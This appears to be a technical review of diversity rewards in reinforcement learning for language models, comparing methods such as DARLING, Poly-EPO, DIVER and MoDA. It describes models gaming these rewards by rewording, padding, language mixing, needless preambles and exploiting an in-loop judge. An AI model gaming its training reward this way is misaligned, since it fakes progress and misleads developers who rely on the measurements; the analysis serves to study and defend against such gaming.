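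DARLING scored higher than GRPO in pass@128 by 7.62 and 10.16 points on the two models. In pass@1, it scored 3.51 points higher on the smaller model. The paper's text gives the larger model's pass@1 gain as 1.90 points, but its results for the individual benchmarks average to a gain of 3.90.

OlympiadBench is again the best check because it is by far the largest of the four benchmarks. After GRPO training, both models scored slightly below their untrained versions on OlympiadBench pass@128, while DARLING solved about 27 more problems than GRPO with the smaller model and about 33 more with the larger one. The change of reward probably caused this improvement. DARLING also stops dividing by the standard deviation, but making only that change to GRPO moved average pass@1 by just 0.1 points. The 4-gram reward, which replaced only the classifier, brought no clear gain.

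All of these results are measurements of accuracy, so they don't show whether the model has learned more strategies or only varies the intermediate steps of its usual strategy and so makes fewer identical mistakes.

### The same pick with a new justification

On open-ended prompts, DARLING raised the number of distinct answers from the 70-billion-parameter Llama model on NoveltyBench from 2.95 to 4.26, while GRPO lowered it to 2.31. The published samples are more mixed. Asked four times where to shop for a leather wallet, the trained model recommends Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and then Bellroy again. The first Bellroy answer mentions thoughtful design and card slots that prevent stretching, and the second, wallet styles and photos. Li and colleagues describe the two as meaningfully distinct because the rationales differ.

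The other samples follow the same pattern. When the prompt asks for a number between 1 and 100, the model picks 53, 73, 67 and 53. When the prompt asks for a random animal, the model names the quokka in two of four answers, with different facts each time.

Whether the repeats should count as different depends on what the user asked for. This user asked for one suggestion and said they didn't need the whole thought process, so the useful content is the name of the shop, and the model gave three different names in four tries. The second Bellroy answer might still be informative to someone planning a purchase. There is even less reason to count the second 53 as different. Three of the four number answers also add padding by attributing the pick to a cryptographically strong random number generator, which is almost certainly false for a model that was just writing text.

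A classifier could still count two responses as different when they make the same pick for different reasons. When Li and colleagues tested language models as judges of open-ended answers, they instructed the models to check whether the second response would add substantially new information. New reasons for the same pick can meet that criterion. For prompts that ask for a pick, a designer could avoid the problem by extracting the pick from each response and comparing only the picks.

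The samples don't show that the diversity reward caused the justifications. They come only from the untrained model, which answered "Amazon" every time, and the DARLING model, so there is no GRPO model to compare against. DARLING also rewards quality, scored by a reward model, and that alone might have favored longer answers. The shift from one shop to three is a real gain whatever the cause.

### Giving rare strategies more weight

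*Rewarding the Rare* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, a different team from DIVER's) replaced the pairwise classifier with a language-model judge. In its method, Uniqueness-Aware RL, the judge reads the problem and all eight rollouts together and groups the rollouts by solution approach. The judge is a larger model from the same family as the one being trained, for example a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 for a 7-billion-parameter one. Its instructions for mathematics are much stricter than DARLING's. Solutions go in separate clusters only if their overarching strategies are completely distinct, and differences in sub-steps don't count.

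The cluster size then scales each rollout's GRPO advantage:

new advantage = A_i / n^α

n is the number of rollouts in the cluster, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the effect. In the group where three correct rollouts use the series formula, one uses the growing square, and four wrong ones use something else, each correct rollout starts with an advantage of +1. With α = 1, each series-formula rollout drops to 0.33 and the growing-square rollout stays at +1. The two strategies then get the same total reinforcement, whereas plain GRPO reinforces the series formula three times as much.

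Because the weight multiplies the advantage and not the reward, it has no effect when all eight rollouts are correct and every advantage is zero. A model therefore gains nothing by misleading the judge on problems it always solves, but the method also can't restore variety on those problems.

The main results use the area under the pass@k curve, which is roughly the average of pass@k over every k up to some limit. With Qwen2.5-7B and a limit of 64, the scores were:

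| Benchmark | Untrained | GRPO | Uniqueness-Aware RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (mathematics) | 0.131 | 0.116 | 0.160 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (mathematics) | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.138 |
| OlympiadBench (physics) | 0.212 | 0.228 | 0.236 |
| MedCaseReasoning (diagnosis) | 0.555 | 0.560 | 0.564 |

The method came first on all four, though the gains in physics and medicine were small. Its advantage over the untrained model on Humanity's Last Exam disappeared when the limit rose to 256. Both scored 0.291 there, and GRPO scored 0.273. With Qwen3-8B, the method also slightly outperformed DAPO and a method that concentrates training on unpredictable tokens.

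The researchers also tracked entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the model's next token is. It fell during GRPO training but stayed higher with their method. Varied phrasing also raises entropy, so this is weak evidence that the model is using more varied strategies.

A human evaluation is more informative. The researchers collected several human solutions to each of 20 AIME problems and merged those with the same core plan. They then sampled 32 solutions from the model, kept the correct ones, and measured the share of human methods that appeared at least once. The trained model matched its untrained version on 16 problems and beat it on the other four. On one geometry problem, it used all five human methods, including a rare one based on similar triangles and symmedians, while the untrained model used two. On a counting problem, it used three of the four methods, while the untrained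 model used one.

This is the best evidence from any of these methods that a judge-based reward can widen the range of strategies, because people did the matching and the solution methods came from outside the model. However, the evaluation compares the trained model with the untrained model instead of a GRPO model, so it can't separate the effect of the new weights from that of reinforcement learning in general. It also fixes the number of attempts but not the number of correct solutions. If training raises the number of correct solutions from 4 to 16 out of 32, the model has four times as many chances to display a method, even if its preferences among methods haven't changed. Finally, the evaluation tests the finished model, so it gives little evidence of how well the judge sorted rollouts during training.

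### Rewarding whole sets

Uniqueness-Aware RL still reinforces only correct rollouts. Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Poly-EPO*, want a promising new strategy to survive a few failures, so they score sets of rollouts instead of individual ones:

set score = (share of rollouts that are correct) × (number of distinct strategies) / (set size)

The model writes eight rollouts per problem, and a judge sorts them by strategy. The program then scores each of the 70 possible sets of four rollouts. A set's advantage is its score minus the average score of all 70 sets, and a rollout's advantage is the average advantage of the 35 sets that contain it.

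Suppose seven rollouts solve the odd-numbers problem with the series formula and the eighth draws the growing square. If all eight are correct, a set that includes the growing square scores 1 × 2/4, or 0.50, and a set without it scores 0.25. The growing-square rollout gets an advantage of +0.125, and each of the others gets −0.018.

Now suppose the growing-square rollout contains an arithmetic slip and gives the wrong answer. A set that includes it scores 0.75 × 2/4, or 0.375, which is still more than the 0.25 for a set without it. The methods treat this group very differently:

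| Method | Each correct series formula | Wrong growing square |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| DARLING | +0.02 | −0.13 |
| Uniqueness-Aware RL (α = 1) | +0.05 | −2.65 |
| Poly-EPO | −0.01 | +0.06 |

The rows use different scales, so only the signs and the ratios within a row matter. Poly-EPO reinforces the failed attempt and slightly discourages the seven correct solutions. Uniqueness-Aware RL instead rewards the common correct solutions, though its weight shrinks that reward, and penalizes the lone failure at full strength. It therefore discourages an unsuccessful new strategy as strongly as GRPO does, which is an odd side effect for a method meant to encourage rare strategies. A designer could avoid this by applying the weight only to positive advantages.

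Poly-EPO tolerates failure, so a wrong rollout can earn reward just by looking unusual. Orney and colleagues observed models writing unintelligible text or guessing the final answer without reasoning. They told the judge to put such rollouts in a separate category that doesn't count toward the number of strategies. This removes the diversity reward for these rollouts, but not for a fluent solution that only appears to use a new method.

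The judge's definition of a strategy makes such mistakes more likely. Two rollouts share a cluster only if they use the same overall plan and the same technique at every key step, so a model can often earn credit by changing a single step. In one of the examples given to the judge, splitting an absolute-value equation into cases and squaring both sides count as two strategies.

On the mathematics benchmarks, Poly-EPO's advantage grew with k. GRPO and a second baseline both fell below the untrained 4-billion-parameter model from about k = 32. The second baseline used the same judge as Poly-EPO but added a separate bonus to each rollout, which was larger for rollouts in smaller clusters. How a designer turns the judge's clusters into a reward may therefore matter as much as the judge. However, Poly-EPO also left out a response-length adjustment that the GRPO baseline included, which may explain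 part of its advantage over GRPO.

Poly-EPO also did well under majority voting. Its answers were more spread out than either baseline's, but the most common one was right at least as often.

The number of strategies among correct rollouts rose steadily during training with Poly-EPO, while it stayed roughly flat with the separate bonus and eventually fell with GRPO. But the same judge, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, counted the strategies and computed the reward, so the count could have risen because the model learned new strategies or because it learned to satisfy this judge. The researchers also found that Poly-EPO's rollouts diverge earlier in the text. They interpret this as commitment to different strategies, but different opening sentences would also make the rollouts diverge earlier.

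Two small tasks were easier to check. In one, the model had to find a pair of numbers that satisfies an equation such as y = x² + 3x + 7, and each different pair counted as a strategy. The judge was hard to fool here because rewording can't create a new pair. Poly-EPO found more than five times as many successful strategies as GRPO on this task and on the other, which involved multiplication. But (1, 11) and (2, 17) are different answers reached by the same method, so success on the first task is little evidence that a model will find a second proof. Orney and colleagues themselves warn that models may learn to exploit the judge.

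### What a misled judge is worth

A simple calculation shows how strong the incentive is. Suppose all eight rollouts are correct and each earns a bonus that depends on n, the size of its cluster, such as 1/n or 1/√n.

| How the judge sorts the eight rollouts | Total with 1/n | Total with 1/√n |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One cluster of eight | 1 | 2.83 |
| Seven and one | 2 | 3.65 |
| Four and four | 2 | 4.00 |
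| Eight clusters of one | 8 | 8.00 |

If each rollout's bonus is 1/n, where n is the size of its cluster, the total bonus equals the number of clusters. With 1/√n, the total also depends on how evenly the rollouts are spread, so two clusters of four give a higher total than clusters of seven and one. Both totals are highest when the judge puts every rollout in its own cluster.

Few problems have eight workable strategies. If the model can carry out three, the highest total reward it can earn without mistakes by the judge is 3 with 1/n weighting, or 4.88 with 1/√n weighting and clusters of 3, 3 and 2. The total can rise to 8 only if the judge makes mistakes. If the problem has just one strategy, any increase in the total depends on the judge's mistakes.

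GRPO cancels any bonus that all eight rollouts share, so only the rows between the first and last produce an update. Suppose the model has always used the series formula, and one rollout phrases it so unusually that the judge separates it from the other seven. With the 1/n bonus, that rollout gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a truly new strategy would. The incentive to vary the phrasing remains even when the judge separates six rollouts and puts only two together, because those two get −1.73 each.

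The choice between 1/n and 1/√n changes the size of this incentive but doesn't remove it. The incentive disappears only if the judge keeps grouping reworded solutions together, even as training selects for rewordings that the judge treats as different solutions.

### Training against a Qwen judge

Lee and colleagues tested a judge under these conditions by training Qwen2.5-3B on MATH problems for 100 steps. They used DIVER's training method but replaced its text metrics with a judge's clusters. They chose an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, as the judge because a commercial model would have cost too much to run throughout training. They gave it the same cautious instructions as the GPT-5.2 judge that they had checked against human labels.

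The experiments tested three bonuses for correct rollouts, where n is the cluster size: 1/√n, 1/n, and a smoothed version of 1/√n that depends less on n. Afterwards, the in-loop judge (Qwen) and the held-out judge (GPT) each estimated how many distinct strategies appear in 16 correct solutions to a problem (cov@16).

| Training | pass@1 | pass@32 | cov@16, GPT | cov@16, Qwen | GPT minus Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
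| None | 15.19% | 60.30% | 2.302 | 2.031 | +0.27 |
| GRPO | 27.81% | 64.44% | 1.786 | 1.702 | +0.08 |
| Bonus of 1/√n | 29.71% | 65.04% | 1.426 | 1.657 | −0.23 |
| Smoothed 1/√n | 29.43% | 64.30% | 1.499 | 1.786 | −0.29 |
| Bonus of 1/n | 29.53% | 66.22% | 1.492 | 1.708 | −0.22 |

Strategy coverage was 18% lower in the model trained with 1/√n than in the untrained model according to Qwen, the in-loop judge, and 38% lower according to GPT, the held-out judge. Pass@1 rose above GRPO's. A developer who watched only accuracy and the in-loop judge would have seen better results and a modest loss of variety.

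By GPT's count, all three judge-trained models cover fewer strategies than the GRPO model, which had no diversity reward. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Across three random seeds, the GRPO model's coverage averaged 1.71 with a standard deviation of 0.09, and all three judge-trained models are more than two standard deviations below that average. But Lee and colleagues didn't repeat the training of the judge-trained models, so it's unknown how much those models' results would vary.

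Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learned to exploit the Qwen judge's preferences, but the evidence for this step is less direct. If the model had learned to mislead Qwen, Qwen's strategy count should have risen well above its count for GRPO. With 1/√n it was lower, at 1.657 against 1.702. With 1/n it was nearly the same, and with the smoothed bonus it was 0.08 higher, which is within the range that different seeds produce under GPT's count. The argument for exploitation therefore rests on the disagreement between the judges. GPT counted more strategies than Qwen for the two models that never trained against Qwen, and fewer for the three that did.

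Some of this shift happens without any judge in training. The gap between GPT and Qwen narrowed from 0.27 to 0.08 under plain GRPO, which is over a third of the total change for the 1/√n model. GPT also counted 0.17 more strategies than a third judge, Claude Sonnet 5, for the untrained model, but 0.24 fewer for a model trained with DIVER's BLEU-based reward. This reversal is about as large as the one between GPT and Qwen, although no model had trained against Claude. The difference between two judges' counts can evidently change just because training changed how the solutions are written.

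In this experiment, the judge reward fairly clearly failed to preserve strategies. The model plausibly learned to exploit Qwen in particular, but the experiment does not establish this. The same numbers could arise if the reward had little effect on strategies and Qwen happened to rate the model's new writing style as more varied than GPT did. One test would be to have people read the pairs of solutions that Qwen counts as different and GPT counts as the same. If most of these pairs are rewordings, and they become more common during training, the case for exploitation would be much stronger.

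### One small model against several larger ones

Lee and colleagues trained a single 3-billion-parameter model with a judge reward, and they say that experiments at other sizes are needed. The positive results come from more models, most of them larger. DARLING used models of 4 to 70 billion parameters, Uniqueness-Aware RL used three of 7 or 8 billion, and Poly-EPO used one of 4 billion on the mathematics benchmarks and one of 1.7 billion on the two small tasks. A small model may have fewer alternative strategies it can carry out, which would make rewording the easier way to earn the bonus.

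But the two sides mostly measured different things. The positive reports rely mainly on pass@k, and the judge-trained 3B models also matched or beat GRPO on pass@1 and, in two of three cases, on pass@32. A model can therefore gain accuracy while losing strategies. Poly-EPO counted strategies with the same judge it used in training, and Qwen judged the 3B models much less harshly than GPT did.

The human evaluation of Uniqueness-Aware RL is the only result that really conflicts with the others. Differences in design might explain this, since that method used a larger judge and gave no reward for variety when every rollout was correct. In the 3B experiment, the judge's clusters determine the entire update for a group of eight correct rollouts, so the judge's mistakes have the most influence when the model has nothing else left to learn. The difference in measurement might also explain it, since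 cov@16 holds the number of correct solutions fixed and the human evaluation didn't.

Running the same held-out judge on all of these models would resolve much of this cheaply. Lee and colleagues paid about $7 per model to have GPT-5.2 sort up to 64 solutions to each of 150 problems.

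## Tying the diversity reward to correctness and quality

Every metric covered so far gives some rewordings a high score. A designer can limit this problem by choosing which rollouts are eligible for the diversity score and how to combine that score with the main reward.

### Adding, multiplying and gating

Suppose a model writes four rollouts for one problem. Two are correct: a plain solution with a diversity score of 0.2, and a padded one with 0.8. Two are wrong: a plain attempt with 0.3, and meaningless text with 1.0. Correctness counts as 1 or 0, and the designer can combine it with diversity in three common ways:

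- Adding: correctness + 0.5 × diversity.
- Multiplying: correctness × diversity, with no weight.
- Correctness gate: 1 + 0.5 × diversity if the answer is correct, and 0 if it is wrong.

The table gives each rollout's reward, with its GRPO advantage in brackets.

| Rollout | Diversity | Adding | Multiplying | Correctness gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, plain | 0.2 | 1.10 (+0.64) | 0.20 (−0.15) | 1.10 (+0.75) |
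| Correct, padded | 0.8 | 1.40 (+1.25) | 0.80 (+1.68) | 1.40 (+1.22) |
| Wrong, plain | 0.3 | 0.15 (−1.30) | 0 (−0.76) | 0 (−0.99) |
| Wrong, meaningless | 1.0 | 0.50 (−0.59) | 0 (−0.76) | 0 (−0.99) |

Adding the diversity reward to the correctness reward penalizes the meaningless text less than half as much as the honest failed attempt. The result is even worse on a problem the model can't solve yet: if the group contained only the two wrong rollouts, the meaningless text would get +1 and the honest attempt −1.

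Multiplying the diversity reward by correctness gives wrong answers no reward, but it also makes a correct solution less likely whenever that solution's diversity is lower than the group's average reward. That average rises as more of the group is correct.

The correctness gate avoids both problems in this group. But like the other two methods, it ranks the padded solution above the plain one, because padding doesn't change the final answer. The model in the 4-gram experiment learned to pad even though wrong answers received no reward.

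For open-ended prompts, Li and colleagues used a reward model's quality score in place of correctness, and compared adding quality and diversity with multiplying them. Before adding, they rescaled both to the same mean and standard deviation so that neither would dominate just because its numbers were larger.

| Reward for the 8-billion-parameter model | Quality (length-adjusted win rate) | Creative-writing win rate | Distinct answers |
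| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quality only | 48.74% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
| Quality + diversity | 53.17% | 69.2% | 5.23 |
| Quality × diversity, advantages divided by the standard deviation | 51.64% | 69.7% | 3.35 |
| Quality × diversity, no division (DARLING) | 55.15% | 68.8% | 5.49 |

DARLING's lead over adding the rewards is small, and Li and colleagues chose to multiply them mainly because that requires no rescaling or weighting. The third row suggests that multiplying isn't better in itself, since it did worse than adding on two of the three measures until the researchers stopped dividing by the standard deviation.

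### When every rollout is correct

A model that solves a problem 90% of the time gets all eight rollouts right in 43% of groups, and one that solves it 99% of the time does so in 92%. Diversity is the only signal left in these all-correct groups, which become more common as training succeeds.

Suppose four rollouts are all correct and pass the gate. Three are plain, with a diversity of 0.2, and the fourth is padded.

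| Padded rollout's diversity | Weight | Divided by the standard deviation? | Advantage, plain | Advantage, padded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | Yes | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| 0.8 | 0.01 | Yes | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| 0.21 | 0.5 | Yes | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | No | −0.075 | +0.225 |
| 0.8 | 0.01 | No | −0.0015 | +0.0045 |

The division cancels both the weight and the size of the difference, so a padded rollout that scores 0.21 instead of 0.20 is reinforced as strongly as one that scores 0.80. Without the division, a small weight keeps the incentive small.

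The weight still matters in mixed groups, even with the division. With groups of eight, diversity scores between 0 and 1, and a correctness gate, a weight λ of at most 1/6 guarantees that no correct rollout gets a negative advantage unless all eight are correct. In the worst case, seven rollouts are correct, one with a diversity of 0 and six with a diversity of 1. The group's mean reward is then (7 + 6λ)/8, so the correct rollout with a diversity of 0, whose reward is 1, falls below the mean only if λ is above 1/6.

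Li and colleagues explain the harm from the division in terms of noise. They treat a reward as true quality plus random error. When a group's responses are about equally good, most of the spread in rewards is error, and dividing by that spread magnifies it. They tested this with three rewards:

| Reward | Quality, with division | Quality, without | Distinct answers, with division | Distinct answers, without |
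| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quality only | 48.74% | 52.57% | 2.08 | 2.28 |
| Quality × 4-gram score | 48.48% | 53.82% | 2.79 | 3.59 |
| Quality × classifier | 51.64% | 55.15% | 3.35 | 5.49 |

Both measures improved for all three rewards, and the largest improvement was in the number of distinct answers with the classifier. The division made little difference in mathematics, but the reward there was either 1 or 0, so a group of all-correct answers produced no update with or without the division. The division matters for such groups only when the reward includes a diversity score.

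*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found a similar but smaller effect in image generation. A model rewarded for rendering requested text legibly learned to produce legible text in noisy images with blurry backgrounds. Leaving out the division raised the images' predicted human preference score from 8.11 to 8.32 and their diversity score from 18.15 to 19.37, with almost no loss of legibility. Both scores remained well below the 9.70 and 21.84 that the model achieved before this training.

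Their own method applies diversity after computing the advantages. It multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbor in the group and leaves negative advantages unchanged, so a correct solution can't get a negative advantage this way. In the four-rollout example, the plain correct solution would get +0.2, the padded one +0.8 and each wrong one −1. When every solution in a group is correct, the method produces no update, as with Uniqueness-Aware RL, so it doesn't reward padding but also can't restore lost variety.

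On a task that required particular combinations of objects, adding this step raised image diversity from 19.98 to 24.95 without lowering accuracy. Nobody appears to have tested this exact rule on written solutions.

### Rewarding diversity in wrong answers

Hu and colleagues tested the correctness gate by training DIVER in four ways, with the diversity bonus given to correct rollouts only, to wrong rollouts only, to all rollouts, or to all rollouts with an added length penalty.

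Test accuracy fell severely when wrong rollouts could earn the bonus, whether or not correct ones could too. Responses also became much longer, because the model used the extra length to collect more diversity reward and the 8,192-token limit left plenty of room for this. The length penalty prevented the growth, but accuracy stayed poor. The gate prevented both problems.

The length penalty's failure shows that length wasn't the main cause of the lost accuracy. Short nonsense can still be unlike everything else in its group.

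The size of the bonus probably wasn't the main cause either. At DIVER's usual settings, a wrong rollout can earn at most 0.065 and a correct one earns at least 1, so the bonus never lifts a wrong rollout above a correct one in the same group. But when all eight rollouts are wrong, they differ only in the bonus, and dividing by the standard deviation makes those small differences count as much as differences in correctness would. The model then learns to write unusual wrong answers on the problems where it most needs to improve.

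Hu and colleagues found that, with the gate in place, test scores changed little across a range of bonus weights, and even a fairly large weight lowered them only slightly. They take this as a sign that the method is robust. But scores would also change little if much of the bonus's effect comes from all-correct groups, where the weight cancels.

### Does DIVER leave the best policy unchanged?

Hu and colleagues also present a proof that adding their bonus doesn't change which policies are optimal, where a policy is the model's rule for choosing each next token. If the proof were correct, the bonus could not lead a model trained to the optimum to pad its responses. But the proof has a gap in how it handles the end of the response.

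The argument uses potential-based reward shaping, a technique they take from a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell. The designer assigns a number called a potential, Φ, to every state. Here a state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and its potential is its diversity. Each new token then earns:

bonus = γ × Φ(text after the token) − Φ(text before the token)

The discount factor γ, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. When the discounted bonuses are added up over a response of T tokens, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. They all cancel, which leaves:

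total bonus = γ^T × Φ(finished response) − Φ(prompt)

If every finished response has zero potential, the total is −Φ(prompt). This is the same for every response to the prompt, so it can't change which response is best. In tasks that end, the technique is safe only under this condition.

DIVER doesn't meet the condition. It sets the prompt's potential to zero and uses the diversity score as the finished response's potential. With γ = 1, the total bonus equals the diversity of the whole response, which is the ordinary additive bonus that the shaping was supposed to improve on.

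The two correct rollouts from the first example disprove the claim. Without a bonus, both earn 1, so always writing the plain solution is an optimal policy. With a bonus weight of 0.5, the plain solution earns 1.10 and the padded one earns 1.40, so always writing the plain solution is no longer optimal.

The proof treats the finished response incorrectly. It subtracts the weighted potential from the expected future reward of every state, including the finished response. But no reward follows a finished response, so its future reward must be zero with or without the bonus. Subtracting the potential there amounts to penalizing the model for its diversity at the end, which the training never does.

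DIVER departs from the theorem in several other ways. A rollout's diversity depends on the other rollouts in its group, so it isn't a fixed property of the text. DIVER also reduces its weight during training, although the theorem assumes a constant weight. The cap and the correctness gate change the bonus further.

Part of the claim still holds, but because of the small weight rather than the shaping. As long as the weight is below 1 and diversity is at most 1, no wrong response can earn more than a correct one. With a weight of 2 and no gate, the meaningless text would earn 2.0 and the plain correct solution only 1.4. Even with a small weight, the model can learn to produce padded correct solutions instead of plain ones.

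Setting the final potential to zero would repair the proof but make the bonus useless. GRPO uses only the total reward for a response, and the bonus would no longer change that total. A diversity reward can have an effect under GRPO only if it changes which responses score best.

### A quality threshold for open-ended prompts

Requests for a story or a cocktail have no correct answer to check. *Forty Shades of Blue* replaces the correctness gate with a quality threshold in a method called MoDA. During training, the model answers each prompt six times, with a different instruction each time, from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6". Each response earns:

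reward = quality reward + 100 × diversity (if quality reaches the threshold) − penalties

The threshold depends on the prompt. Before training, a reward model scores five responses from the untrained model, and these scores set the threshold:

threshold = lowest score + α × (highest score − average score)

Suppose the five scores are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and α is 0.5. The threshold is 2 + 0.5 × (8 − 5) = 3.5, so four of the five original responses would have passed. A gate like this keeps out responses that are clearly worse than the model's usual ones, but it doesn't select the best. The quality reward rises with the reward model's score and levels off well above the threshold.

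A response's diversity score is half the cosine distance between its embedding and that of its nearest neighbor in the group. Unlike average distance, this measure doesn't reward a group for splitting into two clusters of near-identical responses. If the model recommends city A twice and city B twice, every response has an identical neighbor and gets no bonus. Replacing one B with a third city gives both the remaining B and the new city a bonus.

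The ablations use an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to test what happens without the gate. Accuracy is the average over seven general benchmarks, with and without the role instructions. Distance is the average cosine distance between responses to open-ended prompts.

| Training reward | Accuracy, no role | Accuracy, with roles | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training, role instructions only | 62.9% | 56.6% | 0.145 |
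| Quality only | 63.2% | 61.8% | 0.131 |
| Diversity only | 61.1% | 10.7% | 0.993 |
| Quality + 1 × diversity | 67.4% | 68.0% | 0.204 |
| Quality + 10 × diversity | 64.5% | 5.7% | 0.976 |
| Quality + 100 × diversity | 61.6% | 5.4% | 0.970 |
| MoDA (gate, weight 100) | 73.2% | 71.6% | 0.257 |

Without a gate on the diversity reward, the results depend heavily on the reward's weight. A weight of 1 works reasonably well, but at a weight of 10 the model rarely answers questions correctly when given a role. The distances near 1 between answers to the same prompt are another warning sign, because one would expect distances that large only between unrelated texts. With the gate, the model stays accurate even at a weight of 100.

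MoDA's row is somewhat uncertain, because the same 73.2% appears in the main results with a distance of 0.482. This uncertainty hardly weakens the case for gating, because the difference between 71.6% and 5.4% is so large.

The gate seems to work less well when the model reasons in hidden text before it answers. There, MoDA's distance reached 0.909, close to the failed versions' distance, and its quality score on NoveltyBench fell from 4.90 to 3.39. Without hidden reasoning, the score rose from 4.58 to 5.47.

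Some of the added variety is real. Asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades and the untrained one gave 18, a count that rewording can't raise. The cocktail example is more mixed. Asked for a drink made with rum, the untrained model suggested a piña colada three times and a margarita, normally a tequila drink, three times. The trained model suggested six different drinks, but it set one recipe in the "Grand Library of Oasis Prime" and gave another a legend about a ghost ship. Those stories also move the embeddings apart, and a reward model may well score them highly.

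### Penalties for length, language and format

MoDA subtracts penalties for responses over 512 tokens, for answering in the wrong language and for formatting faults such as mentioning the role. These penalties target specific ways of raising the diversity score, so they work only against gaming that the designer anticipated.

The penalties also have to be scaled to the diversity bonus. For most models, the language penalty had a weight of 0.1, a thousandth of the weight on diversity. One model, GLM-4-9B, mixed languages so badly that the researchers raised the weight of its language penalty to 10 or 100 (the paper gives both values). They report that without the language penalty, language mixing lowered quality in some cases. They don't report separate tests of the length and format penalties.

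GLM-4-9B also got around the remaining safeguards by opening its answers with needless phrases such as "As a model...", and its NoveltyBench quality fell from 4.14 to 2.70. The paper attributes the drop to the reward model, which favors wordy answers, and to a length penalty that is the same for every prompt. A limit of 512 tokens doesn't prevent a one-line preamble to a one-word answer. Removing the preambles raised quality by about 20%, to 3.30, so they account for only part of the loss.

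### Other safeguards

A designer can add further protection to either kind of gate. The following measures work against different forms of gaming:

| Safeguard | What it stops | What it leaves | Tests so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score only the text up to the answer | Padding after the answer | Rewording, another language, padding before the answer | No direct test |
| Cap the bonus | Gains from padding beyond the cap | All gaming below the cap | Part of DIVER, but not tested separately |
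| Reduce the bonus over time | Some gaming late in training | Habits learned early, and all-correct groups if advantages are divided by the standard deviation | Part of DIVER, but not tested separately |
| Judge the whole response | Irrelevant or incoherent text | Fluent rewording, and padding that the judge likes | Several, with mixed results |

A program that scores only the text up to the answer should cut the text at the same answer that the checker grades. If it cuts at the last boxed answer, for instance, the model can state its result, digress and then box the result again. Even with a sound rule, training may move the padding to before the answer, and only an experiment can show how often that happens.

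A cap works best when ordinary solutions already score close to it. If plain solutions score 0.2 and the cap is 0.65, padding can still more than triple the diversity score. In the all-correct group of three plain rollouts and one padded one, the padded rollout's advantage stays at +1.73 even with the cap, because dividing by the group's standard deviation scales the smaller difference back up to the same size.

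The cap may have been more effective than this suggests, because DIVER's responses had an average textual diversity of 0.70, which is above the cap. If scores were similar during training, more rewording wouldn't have raised the diversity reward for many rollouts, but Hu and colleagues didn't check this by training a version without the cap.

Reducing the diversity bonus over time fits the idea that a model should explore early and settle on good solutions later. But if rewards are divided by the group's standard deviation, as is usual, cutting the bonus's weight from 0.1 to 0.001 changes nothing in a group where every answer is correct. The designer has to reduce the weight to zero or leave out the division. Even then, a model that has learned to pad its answers may keep doing so, because a reward for correctness alone doesn't penalize padding.

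A correctness gate's basic weakness is that it ignores everything except the answer, and judging the whole response addresses this. DQO reports no padding after a switch to a reward model that scores the full text, but a reward model of this kind failed to catch GLM-4-9B's preambles.

For problems with a known answer, a designer can check both the answer and the reasoning before rewarding diversity. In *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rewrite expert solutions as training material for other models. A rewrite earns a reward only if its final answer is correct and a language-model judge accepts its reasoning. The reward combines a basic amount, a bonus for resembling the original model's usual writing, and a bonus for diversity.

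The program also measures diversity only among the rewrites that passed, so a passing rewrite gets no credit for differing from failed ones. Suppose a group of eight contains two identical correct solutions and six unrelated failures, and the metric gives identical texts a distance of 0 and unrelated ones a distance of 1. Each correct solution has an average distance of 6/7, or 0.86, from the other seven texts, but a distance of 0 from the other correct solution. DIVER compares each rollout with the whole group, so a correct solution can earn a bonus just for being unlike the failures.

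Wang and colleagues compared their gate with a version that gave every rewrite both bonuses. With the gate, 75.0% of rewrites passed the two checks; without it, 71.6% did. A 3-billion-parameter model averaged 21.1% on mathematics benchmarks when trained on the gated rewrites, compared with 19.5% when trained on the ungated ones. These results support gating, but they don't isolate the effect of gating the diversity bonus, because the gate also controlled the other bonus.

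The researchers acknowledge that they didn't check the judge's decisions against human ones.

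## Checking whether a trained model varies its strategies

Gates and penalties keep some forms of gaming from increasing the reward, but the developer still has to check what the model learned. This requires comparing three models: the one trained with the diversity reward, the same model before training, and a copy trained the same way but without the diversity reward. Without that copy, the developer can't separate the effect of the diversity reward from the effect of reinforcement learning in general. All three models should attempt the same problems with the same sampling settings.

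### Reading some solutions

Reading the model's outputs is a sensible first check because it takes very little effort and some failures are obvious. Hu and colleagues present two solutions from a DIVER model as an example of diverse reasoning. The problem concerns lists of k real numbers in which the square of every number equals the product of the whole list. It asks for the smallest k, from 3 upwards, that allows at least 2,009 such lists.

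Both solutions show that the product must be 1, so every number is 1 or −1 and the number of −1s is even. Both then count 2^(k−1) such lists and get k = 12. One justifies the count with the fact that flipping a sign changes whether the number of −1s is even, and the other adds up binomial coefficients. A judge that merges solutions whenever one sentence explains both would probably merge these two.

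The solution that flips signs also leaves out the list of zeros, which has the required property too. The answer is still 12, so an automatic check of the answer does not detect the mistake.

Reading solutions can also reveal a strategy that the model never tries. Lee and colleagues print six correct solutions by Qwen3-8B-Base to a problem about a triangle with AB = 9, BC = 12 and AC = 15. The line that bisects angle C meets AB at D, and the task is to find CD. All six solutions first find that AD = 5 and DB = 4. Four then use a formula for the length of an angle bisector, one uses Stewart's theorem and one uses the law of cosines.

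None of them takes the shortest route, which is to use the right angle at B and get CD = √(12² + 4²) = 4√10 by Pythagoras. Four point out that the triangle has a right angle, but two of those wrongly put it at A, though this doesn't affect their answer.

The solutions should be a random sample, and the reader shouldn't know which model wrote each one, because people who have just trained a model to be varied can easily see variety that isn't there.

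### Length, language and text after the answer

A short program can look for kinds of gaming seen in earlier runs. For each saved version of the model, it should record the average solution length, the share of solutions in an unexpected language, and the amount of text after the graded answer.

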